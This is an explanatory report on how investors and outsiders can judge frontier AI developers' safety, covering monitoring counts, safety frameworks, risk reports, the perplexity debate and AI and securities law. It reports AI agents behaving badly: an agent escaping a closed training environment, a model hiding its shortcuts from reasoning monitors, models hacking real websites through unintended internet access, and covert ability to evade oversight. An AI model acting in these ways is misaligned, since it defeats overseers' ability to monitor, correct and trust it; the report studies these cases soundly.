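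After Texas City, the oil industry began to count leaks and how often safety devices had to act. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* now provides similar counts for AI agents, models that carry out tasks on the company's systems. *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), an article on the Chinese technology site IT之家, reports that in August 2026 a monitor checked more than a billion agent decisions and blocked about 0.002% of them, or at least 20,000 actions. It also reports that another system flags about 100,000 transcripts a week, and people review the 50 or so that seem most urgent.

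Actions blocked by the monitor are near misses, and they can reveal trouble before anyone gets hurt. But the trend is hard to interpret. More blocked actions could mean worse agents or a stricter monitor, and Anthropic could reduce the number by loosening the monitor. Dangerous actions that the monitor fails to recognise aren't counted. Pressure to improve a figure can also hide the problem. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Google, October 2026) describes a training run that accidentally applied a penalty for shortcuts to a model's written reasoning. Afterwards, the model discussed its shortcuts less often and took a larger share of them without mentioning them.

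The time a company takes to fix known faults shows whether it acts on what it learns. None of the Future of Life Institute's 37 indicators measures this directly, and no developer appears to publish it regularly. A company can make its fix time look shorter by counting from a later date. Anthropic's filters were off for contractors for eleven months before anyone noticed, so a fix time counted from discovery would have left out most of the exposure. Investors should ask how long a company took to notice a fault as well as how long it took to fix it.

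### What a company spends, protects and gives up

Anyone who steals a model can remove its filters, so evidence that the filters withstand attacks from users is of limited use unless the model is also secure against theft. The usual security scale, from the research organisation RAND, rates a company by the strongest attacker it could stop, from amateurs at level 1 to the top-priority operations of the most capable states at level 5. For its higher capability thresholds, Anthropic recommends that the industry reach roughly level 4, which covers those states' routine operations, but it does not promise to follow its industry-wide recommendations if other companies don't. A company could claim a level on the strength of its written rules, so checking the claim takes someone with inside access, preferably someone who tries to break in.

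Spending on safety is easier to count. Safety work used about 6% of Anthropic's computing power for AI research and development between 13 and 20 July 2026, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July* (2026). One week of data can't show a trend, and Anthropic cautions that safety research often needs less computing power than training, so a small share doesn't necessarily mean little work is being done.

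The company also calls computing power "among the most verifiable inputs", according to Wheatley (2026) in *Anthropic details practical metrics to help monitor the speed of AI development*. That is true of the total, but less true of how the total is divided into categories, because work that makes a model follow instructions better can count as safety or as product development. *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Dean and Larsen, 2026) proposes that companies log every job with its user, model and data. Dean and Larsen think that a company under pressure could still cheat the basic version of this system, but that further auditing would limit the error to about 6%. Such an audit could confirm the cut they use as an example, in which capabilities research falls from 66% of computing power to 20%. If the error is in percentage points, though, a company that uses 6% of its computing power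 for safety could appear to use none, and a company that uses none could appear to use 6%.

Counting safety staff or papers has the same labelling problem. *How Much of AI Labs' Research Is Safety?* found that safety work made up a falling share of Anthropic's publications, but acknowledged that this may be because the rest of the company started publishing more.

Delaying a release costs money, so it is harder to fake than a report. OpenAI says it paused training and testing of its most capable models in September 2026 after an agent escaped from a closed training environment. *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (Constantin, 2026) quotes the company as saying that this came "at a real competitive cost". But outsiders rarely know when a model would otherwise have come out, so a developer can pass off an ordinary delay as caution. Other delays are forced on the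 developer, as when the US Commerce Department ordered Fable 5 suspended within days of its launch in June. A past delay also doesn't guarantee another. The Future of Life Institute found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped promises to pause unilaterally.

The share of tests run by outsiders would measure how much a reader depends on the company's word, but a quick trial counts as much as a deep investigation. For METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), the evaluators saw a great deal of internal evidence. Anthropic then redacted most of what they had found most informative, though METR could publish its main conclusions and disclose that the redactions mattered. One assessment like this is probably worth more than twenty shallow tests, yet it would barely change the share.

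| Indicator | What it measures | Warning or record? | Who can check it | How to game it | Published in late 2026? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous-capability test results | What the model could help someone do, or do itself | Warning | Outsiders in part; fully only with the filters off | Test half-heartedly, or use tests that miss the danger | Yes, by the leading developers, in differing forms |
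| Resistance of safeguards | How often attacks succeed | Warning | Bounty participants and hired testers | Choose weak attackers; block harmless requests too | In part |
| Incidents and near misses | Harm done, and failures caught in time | Incidents are a record; near misses can warn | Mostly the company; victims and journalists see some | Define incidents narrowly; loosen the monitor | In part: Anthropic's monitoring figures, OpenAI's reports on misuse |
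| Time to fix known faults | How long the company leaves a danger open | Both | Whoever reported the fault | Start the clock late; count a partial fix | No regular figure |
| Security level | The strongest thief the company could stop | Warning | Auditors with inside access | Count written rules as working defences | Goals and some controls, not a confirmed level |
| Staff and computing power for safety | Effort, not results | Weak warning | Auditors with payroll and computing logs | Relabel other work as safety | Anthropic, for one week's computing power |
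| Releases delayed | What the company will give up for safety | Record of a decision | Few people outside the company | Blame an ordinary delay on safety | Case by case |
| Share of tests run by outsiders | How independent the evidence is | Neither; it helps in judging the other figures | The testers | Commission many shallow tests | Names of some testers, not a share |

### The argument over perplexity

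In November and December 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic debated whether one number could track how capable models are becoming. Stronger models need stronger safeguards, so outsiders could use such a number to decide when to look more closely, as lenders use a debt ratio. The number wouldn't measure safety itself.

*Perplexity and Intelligence*, by OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki (2026), proposed perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text. A model that always gives the correct next word a probability of one in four has a perplexity of 4, and better predictors score lower. Developers usually report the logarithm of perplexity, which they call loss. *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (overfeed.news, 2026) reports that loss was about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 and 0.91 for GPT-4, and that OpenAI has since brought it below 0.8. A model with a loss of about 0.76 began to produce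 groundbreaking mathematics.

Pachocki wants developers to agree on limits, based on perplexity and other measurements, and not to cross them until they can understand and monitor their models well enough. OpenAI's chief executive and president took up the idea on 30 November, but they left out terms that a loan covenant sets in advance. As Constantin notes, they didn't specify the first limit, who would check it or what would happen to a company that crossed it.

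In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026) replied for Anthropic on 4 December, publishing the company's own loss curve and three objections to using loss as a limit. The most important is that developers measure loss after the first stage of training, when the model has learned to predict text, so it doesn't reflect the second stage, reinforcement learning, in which the model practises tasks and receives rewards for success. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) compares two OpenAI models, GPT-4o and o3, which had roughly the same loss but scored 127 and 149 on a capability index that puts many benchmarks on a common scale of difficulty. *Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)* explains the index's method.

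Perplexity can rank models in the wrong order. oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026), a Japanese summary of Kaplan's reply, lists GPT-4.5 with a better loss than o3 (0.876 against 0.902) but a lower capability score (137 against 149). It also reports Kaplan's other two objections, that developers could shift perplexity by changing the training mix or the test format, and that a limit would push them towards reinforcement learning, which may be more dangerous.

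*Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (Larsen, Lifland and Westover, 2026) gives an absurd example of how a company might game a perplexity limit. A model that never produced the letter Z could still be extremely capable, but its perplexity would be infinite because it would give zero probability to any text containing a Z. The company could then have a very strong model and still be on the permitted side of the limit. Auditors would catch that trick, but they might miss subtler ones.

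Perplexity also penalizes misplaced confidence, as *Perplexity Cannot Always Tell Right from Wrong* (2026) shows mathematically. Suppose one model answers nine of ten yes-or-no questions correctly and is 99.9% sure every time, including when it is wrong. A second model gets eight right and is 80% sure every time. The first has a perplexity of about 2.0 and the second about 1.65. Lower perplexity is better, so the less accurate model looks better.

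The figures can still be useful. Don't Worry About the Vase's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026) accepts that companies' numbers aren't comparable yet, and argues that the trend within one company's models matters most at first. Larsen and colleagues think a third party could fairly easily build a shared test set. They support a limit even in its present form, though they worry that developers would keep inventing better training methods during a pause and then advance suddenly when it ended. Kaplan's objections seem strong against using perplexity as the only limit, but much weaker against publishing it. An investor can treat a sudden fall in loss as a reason to ask for new capability tests, provided they don't take a steady loss as good news.

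### A short set to use now

An outsider could start with dangerous-capability results, reading each score alongside the test's maximum and how much effort the testers made. These results don't measure how well the filters work or whether the model would use its abilities harmfully without being asked.

The most useful record for the filters shows how many serious attacks were made, how many succeeded, and what share of harmless requests was refused. If a developer publishes only part of this, a customer or investor can ask for the rest. Even a full record omits theft of the model and any attacker who keeps a working method secret.

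Investors can also use company reports and the press to build their own log of serious incidents, recording when each fault began, when the company noticed it and when the company fixed it. The log will omit faults that nobody has noticed or that the company has kept quiet about, so a year without entries is weak evidence of safety, especially at a company that rarely reports anything.

Finally, outside evaluators' statements about what they could access and what was redacted help a reader decide how far to trust the other three indicators. These statements can't cover evidence that the evaluators didn't know existed.

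## Publishing a safety framework and reporting against it

An investor can read a developer's safety framework alongside its risk reports, which record what the developer found and did, much as a lender reads a loan agreement alongside the borrower's accounts. But unlike a borrower, the developer writes the framework alone and can rewrite it at any time.

### How Anthropic's framework works

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), in force since 8 July, sets four thresholds. Two concern chemical and biological weapons. The third covers misaligned models, which pursue aims their developer didn't intend, when they have enough access to sabotage important work. The fourth covers automated research. A model crosses this threshold if it could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at no more than five times the cost, or if automation roughly doubles the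 pace of AI progress.

Each threshold has two lists of safeguards, one that Anthropic plans to put in place whatever its rivals do and one that it recommends to the whole industry. The recommendations are much more demanding. For automated research, Anthropic recommends that a developer show that no employee, including the chief executive, could use the models to cause a catastrophe. Anthropic itself promises to keep central records of its AI development, test its models' behaviour, carry out ambitious security projects and publish reports. A partner who wants to hold the company to its commitments should quote from the first list.

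The policy also requires a Frontier Safety Roadmap, a list of dated goals that Anthropic grades itself on and describes as "not hard commitments". Some goals are easy to check, such as beating the bounty participants at getting past its biological filters. According to Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026), the company set this goal in February with "moderate confidence" and a deadline of January 2027, and met it in October. An automated attacker matched or beat the best human entry in all 24 comparisons and took a day or two, while the bounties had taken weeks or months.

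Other goals are vaguer. Anthropic (2026) moved the deadline for a prototype of a highly secure research environment from May to September, then declared the work "broadly achieved" although it had given little attention to the accompanying physical security. It retired its alignment goal in October without a replacement and acknowledged that it had tested its safety arguments less extensively than it intended. The main security goal is to complete a "strong majority" of a list of improvements, so the company can skip the hardest ones.

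The risk reports, due every three to six months, cover every model on sale, plus any internal model that poses significantly greater misalignment or research-automation risks than earlier ones. For each danger, Anthropic has to give its evidence, describe its safeguards, estimate the remaining risk and discuss whether a threshold has been crossed. It must also list noteworthy departures from the practices in its last report, so readers can check one report against the next. If a new internal model that poses significantly more risk appears between reports, Anthropic has 30 days to publish an analysis.

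Anthropic may redact a report to obey the law, to protect trade secrets or privacy, or to keep dangerous details from attackers. It must disclose each redaction and try to give a brief reason. At least 200 employees see the full text and can object if the public version is misleading. Before July, all staff with regular clearance were entitled to see the full text.

Outside review is automatically required only when a report covers a model past the automated-research threshold and is too heavily redacted for outsiders to judge its conclusion. Anthropic decides whether its models have crossed the threshold. The Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps choose the company's directors, can also demand a review. The reviewer can't have a financial interest in Anthropic, receives a nearly complete version of the report, and may publish any criticism that doesn't reveal confidential information.

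### What the August 2026 risk report concluded

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published on 14 August, describes the company's models as of 15 July. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) reports that Anthropic raised its rating of misalignment risk from "very low" to "low", citing recent cybersecurity incidents. Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns as Claude Models Show Early Signs* (2026) reports that the company also rated the risks from weapons and automated research as low, but was less confident in the rating for automated research. Anthropic said AI was making its research significantly faster, though not yet twice as fast. It also disclosed Model 2, an internal model slightly stronger than anything it sold, which it did not plan to release. Customers can't test an unreleased model, so they depend on the company to disclose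 it.

The misalignment rating rests on eight claims. *Making sense of the misalignment risk model*, a reader's guide to the argument, explains that Anthropic splits the risk into parts and treats each as a product:

risk = chance that the misalignment exists × harm if it does × share of that harm the company fails to prevent

Anthropic fills in the formula with words instead of numbers. It says it is "very unlikely" that its models have severe, widespread misalignment that nobody has noticed, and "somewhat likely" that it could prevent a catastrophe if they did. One reader might take the first phrase to mean 1% and the second to leave a 20% chance of failure, which makes the overall risk 0.2%. Another might assume 10% and a 45% chance of failure, which makes it 4.5%. These estimates differ by a factor of more than twenty, and neither includes the size of the harm.

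The most important claim is that the models are unlikely to have strong "covert capabilities", the ability to get around Anthropic's oversight without leaving evidence. Several later claims treat the absence of observed sabotage as a sign that there is none, but this is weak evidence if the models could hide sabotage. The blogger Zvi, in *Anthropic Risk Report*, objects that Anthropic has already missed misbehaviour that no model was hiding. In one evaluation, models had unintended access to the internet 141,006 times and hacked real websites in three incidents, and the company noticed only when trouble at OpenAI prompted it to search old records. That seems a strong objection to any argument that Anthropic would have noticed sabotage. Anthropic's claims alone pointed to a "very low" risk, but it chose "low" to allow for some uncertainty. Zvi also credits the company for disclosing alarming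 facts it could have withheld.

The policy did not require Anthropic to have this report reviewed, because the company had placed its models below the automated-research threshold and the Trust had not requested a review. METR reviewed the research section anyway, using a private version and other internal data. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that the risk was low, but finds it plausible that the July models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold. The review came out on 5 November, twelve weeks after the report, so an investor who relied on the August report alone would not have known how close the judgment was. Two weeks after the review, Techkoll's *Anthropic har aktiverat en del av sitt säkerhetsramverk inför börsintroduktionen* (2026) relayed a Financial Times report that Anthropic had activated part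 of its policy.

### How OpenAI and Google DeepMind differ

The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework tracks biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks and AI self-improvement, with two levels for each. A model at the "High" level needs adequate safeguards before release, and one at the "Critical" level also needs them during development. The September 2025 version of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework covers similar dangers and adds harmful manipulation, where a model could change people's beliefs and behaviour on a large scale. When a model reaches one of the framework's "critical capability levels", the company reviews a safety case before releasing the model.

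Both frameworks set a separate threshold for cyberattacks, the clearest difference from Anthropic's August report, which did not treat them as one of its main dangers. A developer can therefore report that it is below all its thresholds because none of them covers the danger a particular customer cares about.

The three companies also report differently. OpenAI and Google publish most of their results model by model, at release. This gives customers timely information about the product they are buying but covers less about models that stay inside the company. Anthropic also publishes documents for individual models, and its risk reports add an overall assessment of the company. OpenAI and Google leave outside review largely to their own discretion.

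All three reserve the option to do less if competitors do less. OpenAI may relax its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk model without comparable safeguards, provided it says so publicly and judges that the change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk. Google DeepMind has said its adoption of its own measures may depend on whether others adopt similar ones.

### What the law requires

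California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53), which took effect on 1 January 2026, makes much of this reporting mandatory for some developers. Its main duties apply to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue that have trained a model using more than 10²⁶ computing operations. They must publish a framework, follow it and review it every year. If they change it materially, they have 30 days to publish the new version and their reasons. With each new frontier model, they must also publish a summary of their catastrophic risk assessments and say how far outsiders were involved.

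New York's governor signed the RAISE Act in December 2025, and it takes effect on 1 January 2027. As amended, it closely follows California's law but gives companies less time to report an incident and sets higher penalties for repeat violations.

The European Union's AI Act has applied to general-purpose models since 2 August 2025, and the European Commission has been able to fine their providers since 2 August 2026. The strictest duties apply to models with "systemic risk", which the Act presumes for any model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of California's threshold. Companies can show that they comply by following a voluntary code of practice, published in July 2025. Those that sign its safety chapter send the EU's AI Office their framework and a detailed report on each model with systemic risk.

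| | California, SB 53 | New York, RAISE Act | EU AI Act and code of practice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | Duties from August 2025, fines from August 2026 |
| What the public sees | Framework; a report with each new frontier model | Much as in California | Summaries of the framework and model reports, where needed to reduce risk |
| What only regulators see | Incident reports; summaries of risk from internal use, normally every three months | Incident reports | Full frameworks, model reports and incident reports |
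| Deadline for reporting an incident | 15 days, or 24 hours if people are in imminent danger | 72 hours | 2 to 15 days under the code, depending on the harm |
| Largest penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

None of these laws gives investors a full list of incidents. California exempts the reports from its public records law and will publish only an anonymised annual summary, starting in 2027. It also defines an incident narrowly. Loss of control over a model counts only if someone is killed or injured. A model deceiving its developer to escape monitoring can count without an injury, but only if this happens outside tests designed to provoke it and shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe. The three website hacks that Anthropic found in its old records might well fall outside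 the definition. A partner who wants to hear about such events should ask for a contract that requires the developer to report them and defines incidents more broadly than California does.

SB 53 forbids developers to make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk from their models or how they manage it. It also forbids large developers to mislead the public about whether they follow their frameworks. Statements made in good faith that were reasonable in the circumstances are exempt. Only California's attorney general can enforce the law, whereas investors can sue over misleading securities disclosures themselves. In the EU, the Commission can fine a company that answers its requests with incorrect, incomplete or misleading information.

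California's penalty seems too small to deter a large developer by itself. A company with $10 billion in revenue would pay at most $1 million for a violation, while the EU could fine it $300 million. The rule against false statements also works better for facts than for judgments. An attorney general could show that filters were off when a company said they were on, but would struggle to show that a risk rating of "low" was false. And because California can penalise a developer for breaking its own framework, a framework that promises little carries the least legal risk.

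A company's best-known safety framework may not be the one the law enforces. Anthropic keeps its *Responsible Scaling Policy* voluntary and handles the requirements of laws such as SB 53 in separate documents. Its Transparency Hub (Anthropic, 2026), last updated in July, lists a Frontier Compliance Framework alongside the policy. The compliance framework is the place to start for readers who want to know which promises a regulator can enforce.

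### The promise to pause

Anthropic used to promise to hold back dangerous models whatever its competitors did. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) describes a commitment "not to train or deploy models capable of causing catastrophic harm" unless safeguards keep the risk acceptable. Version 3.0 ended that promise on 24 February 2026.

The company's reason was that one developer can't make the world safe by stopping alone. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) argues that if a careful developer pauses while others continue, the least careful will set the pace and the careful one will lose its ability to do safety research. It acknowledges that this had not yet happened. Holden Karnofsky, who led the rewrite, adds in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that some of the old requirements were distorting the company's safety work.

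Anthropic replaced its old promise with two conditional ones. If it has a highly capable model and clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one, it will delay until it can make a strong argument that the catastrophic risk is contained. If all competitors with such models have strong safety measures, it will delay until its own are at least as good. Neither promise requires a delay if Anthropic is in a close race with even one careless rival. A pause would also hurt Anthropic most in that situation, so an investor shouldn't count on one.

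Critics replied that people had relied on the old promise. One commenter on *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* recalled that Anthropic employees had called the policy an explicit commitment and invited outsiders to hold the company to it. Zvi, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, writes that people had made important decisions based on such promises. In *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, the research organisation GovAI prefers honesty about constraints to commitments that a company won't keep, but worries that other developers will use the change as an excuse to weaken their own commitments.

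Anthropic's argument about competition is reasonable, and the other two companies had already written similar exceptions into their frameworks. But Anthropic already had competitors when it made the promise in September 2023, so the argument is a weak response to people who relied on the promise during the 29 months it lasted.

Anthropic paused releases even though its policy no longer required it to. *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026) reports that on 30 November the company suspended the general release of new advanced models so that safety and security could keep up. This is good evidence that the company will sometimes give up sales for safety. But an investor couldn't have predicted the pause from the policy, and version 3.4 sets no conditions for ending such a pause.

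### What accountants do when the rules change

A company that follows US accounting standards can change an accounting policy only if a new standard requires the change or the company shows that the new policy is preferable. In the second case, a listed company normally files a letter in which its auditor agrees that the policy is preferable. The company must then recalculate the earlier years in its accounts as if it had always used the new policy, where practicable.

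Suppose Corran Castings, the invented manufacturer, earned $7 million last year and $8 million this year, then changes how it values its stock of metal. Under the new method, this year's profit is $10 million, which looks like 43% growth from last year's published $7 million. But last year's profit would have been $11 million under the new method, so by that measure profit fell by 9%. Recalculating last year's profit stops Corran from presenting a change of method as an improvement in the business.

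Safety thresholds need the same treatment. Under Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.1* (2026), one way to cross the automated-research threshold was for AI progress to reach twice the rate the company would expect without much help from AI. Version 3.4 also requires progress to reach twice the fastest rate that developers sustained before AI contributed much. Suppose a capability index rose by at most 10 points a year in that earlier period. It now rises by 13 points a year with AI's help, but would rise by only 6 without it because the easy gains are gone. The 13-point rise would exceed the 12 points required under version 3.1 but fall well short of the 20 required under version 3.4.

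Anthropic explains that the threshold is meant to catch the start of dramatic self-improvement, which AI that merely offsets a slowdown might never produce. That is a fair reason, but the new wording took effect one week before the date that the August report covers. The threshold also helps determine when outside review is compulsory and when the promises about competitors apply, so raising it makes both less likely to take effect. If Anthropic followed accounting practice, it would rate the same models under both wordings. It came close to doing this for novel weapons, when it conceded that its models might meet the old wording.

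Accountants also treat a change of policy differently from a new estimate or the correction of an error. A reworded threshold is a change of policy. The higher misalignment rating was a new estimate, prompted by incidents. Anthropic was correcting an error when it raised its February rating for biological risk after finding that contractors had worked without filters. Investors learn the most from errors about whether to trust the next report. Developers should label which kind of change they are making, because otherwise all three appear only as a different rating.

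Accountants also can't relax a standard they have failed to meet, because a separate body sets it. In 2024, according to Anthropic (2026), the company finished a round of tests three days after its three-month deadline. It disclosed the lapse and extended the interval to six months, arguing that rushed tests were worse. In May 2025, eight days before it first applied its next security standard to a model, it stopped requiring that standard to protect against sophisticated insiders. Each change may have been sensible, but Anthropic's board approved the policy without needing an outside standard-setter's agreement.

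### Reading two versions side by side

Anyone who relies on a framework should compare each new version with the last. This takes about an afternoon, and most of it needs no technical training.

1. **Get both complete texts.** Anthropic's website lists marked-up comparisons for versions 2.2, 3.1, 3.2 and 3.3, but none for 3.0, which changed the most. For that one, use a document-comparison program and expect to do some of the matching by hand.
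2. **Copy out every promise in the old version and find it in the new one.** Look for a "will" that has become "aim to" or "expect to", and for promises that have turned into recommendations for the industry.
3. **Follow each changed definition through the document.** Search for every place that uses the term. In Anthropic's policy, the meaning of "highly capable" affects outside review and the promises about competitors as well as the research threshold.
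4. **Rate the developer's newest models under both versions.** If the published evidence isn't enough, ask the company for its own answer under the old wording.
5. **Put the change on a calendar.** Mark the releases, reports and share sales around it. A threshold that moves shortly before a model would have crossed it deserves a direct question to the company, even though the timing may be innocent.
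6. **Read the company's explanation last,** and compare it with your own list. Anthropic described the changes in version 3.1 as "mostly clarificatory", while acknowledging that some of those to the research threshold were substantive.
7. **Record what got stricter too.** Version 3.2 gave the Trust the power to demand outside reviews, and version 3.4 made it compulsory to disclose redactions. A reader who notes only the weaker promises will misjudge the company.
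8. **Check that the related documents still agree.** In October, Anthropic's Roadmap still contained a passage from February that called the risk of catastrophic sabotage "very low", two months after the risk report had raised the misalignment rating to "low". It also used the old description of the novel-weapons threshold, which the company had replaced in May.

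## Writing risk factors that tell investors something

A developer that sells shares to the public must also describe its dangers in the risk factors section of its securities filings, which tells investors what could make their investment lose value. The SEC's rule, Item 105, requires disclosure of material risks only. The company must give each one a descriptive heading, explain concisely how it affects the business, and avoid warnings that would fit any company.

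The Pomerantz Monitor's *The Impact of AI on Corporate Risk Reporting* (2026) reports that by August 2025 nearly three-quarters of S&P 500 companies had flagged AI as a material risk. When so many companies give the same warning, investors can't use it to tell which of them have a problem.

### How the rules grew

The SEC first published guidance on risk factors in 1964, when it told companies making speculative offerings to summarise the main risks near the front of the prospectus. For the next four decades, the requirement applied only to offerings.

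The Private Securities Litigation Reform Act of 1995 gave companies a reason to write about risk elsewhere too. Under the Act, investors generally can't win damages over a forecast that turns out wrong if the company labelled it as a forecast and added "meaningful cautionary statements" about what could change the result. This protection doesn't cover misstatements about the past or forecasts made in an initial public offering. A developer going public therefore has to rely on an older and less certain court doctrine, and investors can sue it over a material error in the prospectus without proving that anyone meant to deceive them.

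The SEC extended risk factors to annual reports in 2005, with updates in quarterly reports. Atkins, who now chairs the agency, supported the change as a commissioner. In his February 2026 speech, *SEC Chair Atkins Discusses the Rise of Texas as a Delaware Rival*, he recalls that the commissioners expected two or three pages on "what keeps management up at night". Anthropic's prospectus has more than 90 pages of risk disclosures, according to Law360's *Anthropic's 'Existential Risks' Warning Sets Stage For AI IPOs*.

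The SEC (2020) tried to make lists of risk factors shorter and easier to use. Its new rule required companies to disclose "material" risks instead of the "most significant" ones. Companies also had to group the risks under headings, put generic ones last and add a summary of up to two pages if the section ran past 15 pages. Many companies kept the long list and put a summary on top. Atkins notes that the section became longer at many large companies.

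A long list of risks makes sense for the company. Suppose a lawyer thinks that leaving out a remote danger has a one-in-a-thousand chance of leading to a lawsuit costing $20 million. The omission has an expected cost of $20,000, while another paragraph costs perhaps $500, so the lawyer adds the paragraph and does the same for 99 other remote dangers. The investor then has 100 more paragraphs to read and no way to tell which ones worry the managers. Removing an old warning is also unattractive, because if the harm then happens, the company will look as if it hid something.

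Law firms treat risk factors partly as a defence. White & Case's *Key considerations for updating 2025 annual report risk factors* calls well-drafted ones crucial for answering allegations of fraud, though it also tells companies to tailor them to their own circumstances. SEC staff sometimes insist on that tailoring. Hope, Hu and Lu (2016), in *The benefits of specific risk-factor disclosures*, describe a reviewer who told Eagle Materials, a supplier of building materials, that a warning about its pension assets was "too broad and generic". But reviewers can't do much about a list of a hundred risks if the company can justify each one.

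Atkins has suggested two remedies. If risk factors exist mainly to inform investors, the SEC or each company could publish a separate list of risks common to most businesses, and the filing would cover only the rest. If they exist mainly to defend companies in court, the SEC could protect companies that don't mention the effects of publicised events likely to affect most companies. Foley's *SEC Chair Paul Atkins Pushes Risk Factor Reform* (2026) says filings could become shorter, but questions how far such a rule would protect companies from private suits and SEC enforcement.

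Either change could usefully remove stock warnings about AI from the filings of banks and retailers. Frontier developers are a harder case. Criminals who use AI to break into computers are a general risk for most companies, but a specific risk for the company that built the model they use. The SEC would need to stop developers from treating that specific risk as a general one.

Neither idea has become a rule. Fenwick's *SEC Publishes Spring 2026 Reg Flex Agenda* (2026) lists a broad proposal on disclosure for October 2026, and Hunton expected in *A Preview of SEC Fall Rulemaking for Public Companies* that it might cover risk factors. The SEC's November release, *Executive Compensation Disclosure Reform* (2026), covers executive pay and does not change Item 105. Another proposal from May would give newly public companies a longer period of lighter duties, according to Manatt's *SEC Proposes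 Significant Changes to Advance “Make IPOs Great Again” Agenda* (2026). For now, a developer should follow the 2020 rule when writing its risk factors.

### What investors learn from risk factors

Researchers have mostly tested whether risk factors are useful by comparing word counts with market activity. Kravet and Muslu (2013) counted sentences with risk-related words in annual reports from 1994 to 2007. When a company's count rose from one year to the next, trading increased around the filing, the share price became more volatile and analysts' revised forecasts varied more. The effects were weaker for changes that set a company apart from others in its industry, so investors may have been reacting largely to risks shared across the industry.

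*The information content of mandatory risk factor disclosures in corporate filings* (Campbell, Chen and colleagues, 2013) studied the section that the 2005 rule created. Companies facing greater risk disclosed more, and they wrote more about the kinds of risk they faced. Companies with heavy debts, for example, wrote more about debt. The number of risk words also helped predict future share volatility, even after allowing for past volatility. These results count against the common complaint that risk factors are pure boilerplate. However, a statistical model could predict about 80% of the variation in how much companies disclosed, so only a fairly small part could have surprised anyone.

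Hope and colleagues measured how specific companies' risk factors were by counting the names of people, places and organisations, along with dates, times, percentages and sums of money, and dividing the total by the number of words. The more specific a company's risk factors were, the more its share price moved in the three days around the filing and the more heavily investors traded its shares.

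The researchers also tested whether companies that write specifically have more volatile shares anyway. They compared the wording of reports filed in 2006 with market reactions between 2001 and 2004, before the SEC required the section. The link disappeared, which makes it more likely that investors were responding to the text. But the reaction appeared only among companies with relatively little to fear from competitors reading their filings, so the result may not apply well to a secretive AI developer.

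Specific wording also seemed to help professional analysts. Morgan Stanley's analysts give each share an optimistic, a central and a pessimistic value. If they understand a company's risks, a wide gap between the optimistic and pessimistic values should be followed by a large surprise in the share price over the next year. Hope and colleagues found this pattern only for companies with more specific risk factors.

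Investors often miss changes to the wording of company reports. *Lazy Prices* (Cohen, Malloy and Nguyen, 2020) compared companies' annual and quarterly reports from 1995 to 2014 with their earlier ones. Buying shares in the companies that changed their text least, and betting against those that changed it most, earned up to about 7% a year more than the usual measures of risk would explain. For changes in the risk factor section alone, the figure was 1.88% a month, or over 22% a year. Investors would have earned less after trading costs, and the opportunity may have shrunk once the study drew attention to it.

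The profit was possible because share prices hardly reacted when the companies filed their reports. In February 2010, for instance, the medical supplier Baxter added warnings about regulators' treatment of its infusion pumps. Its shares did not react until the spring, when bad news about the pumps came out.

Length may explain why investors miss such changes. *The Information Content of Risk Factor Disclosures in Quarterly Reports* found that companies that updated their risk factors in a quarterly report had lower share returns around the filing than those that did not. A quarterly update can be short because it need only cover what has changed, but the same edit in an annual report may be a few sentences among dozens of pages.

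Lenders' reactions give companies some reason to be open about risks. *The Effect of Risk Factor Disclosures on the Pricing of Credit Default Swaps* (Chiu et al., 2017) found that the cost of insuring a company's debt against default fell after risk factor disclosures became available. Lenders charge extra for uncertainty about a borrower, so a company may pay less to borrow if it describes a danger than if it leaves lenders to guess.

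Some of this evidence may be out of date. *Are Risk Factor Disclosures Still Relevant?* (Beatty, Cheng and Zhang) notes that most of it predates the financial crisis and reports weaker reactions afterwards. The studies also can't prove that better wording leads to better decisions, and they provide little evidence about dangers as rare as an AI catastrophe. But they agree fairly well that risk factors contain information, much of it in the specific details and in what the company has changed since last year.

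An investor can look for those changes by hand. *Changes in Risk Factor Disclosures and the Variance Risk Premium* (2022) matches the captions in two successive annual reports and lists those that the company added or removed, and doing the same for one developer might take an hour. A new caption about stolen models, or the removal of one about independent testing, would be worth asking the company about.

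### When the harm has already happened

Facebook warned in its 2016 annual report that improper access to users' data could harm its business and reputation. The company already knew that Cambridge Analytica, a political consultancy, had improperly obtained data on many users. When newspapers revealed the scale of the misuse in March 2018, Facebook's shares fell by nearly 18% in less than two weeks, reducing its market value by more than $100 billion. Shareholders sued. The SEC brought a separate case over the same kind of hypothetical warning, which Facebook settled for $100 million in 2019.

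In the shareholders' case, Facebook argued that risk factors are about the future, so a warning that something could happen doesn't imply that it never has. It also said it had no reason at the time to think the misuse had hurt its business, which was the harm it had warned about. A district court dismissed the claims. In 2023 the Court of Appeals for the Ninth Circuit, which covers California and other western states, revived some of them. The majority held that a company can mislead investors by presenting a risk as hypothetical when it has already occurred, even if the damage to the business is not yet known. One judge disagreed because the warning was about damage to the business, and the shareholders had not shown that any had occurred by then.

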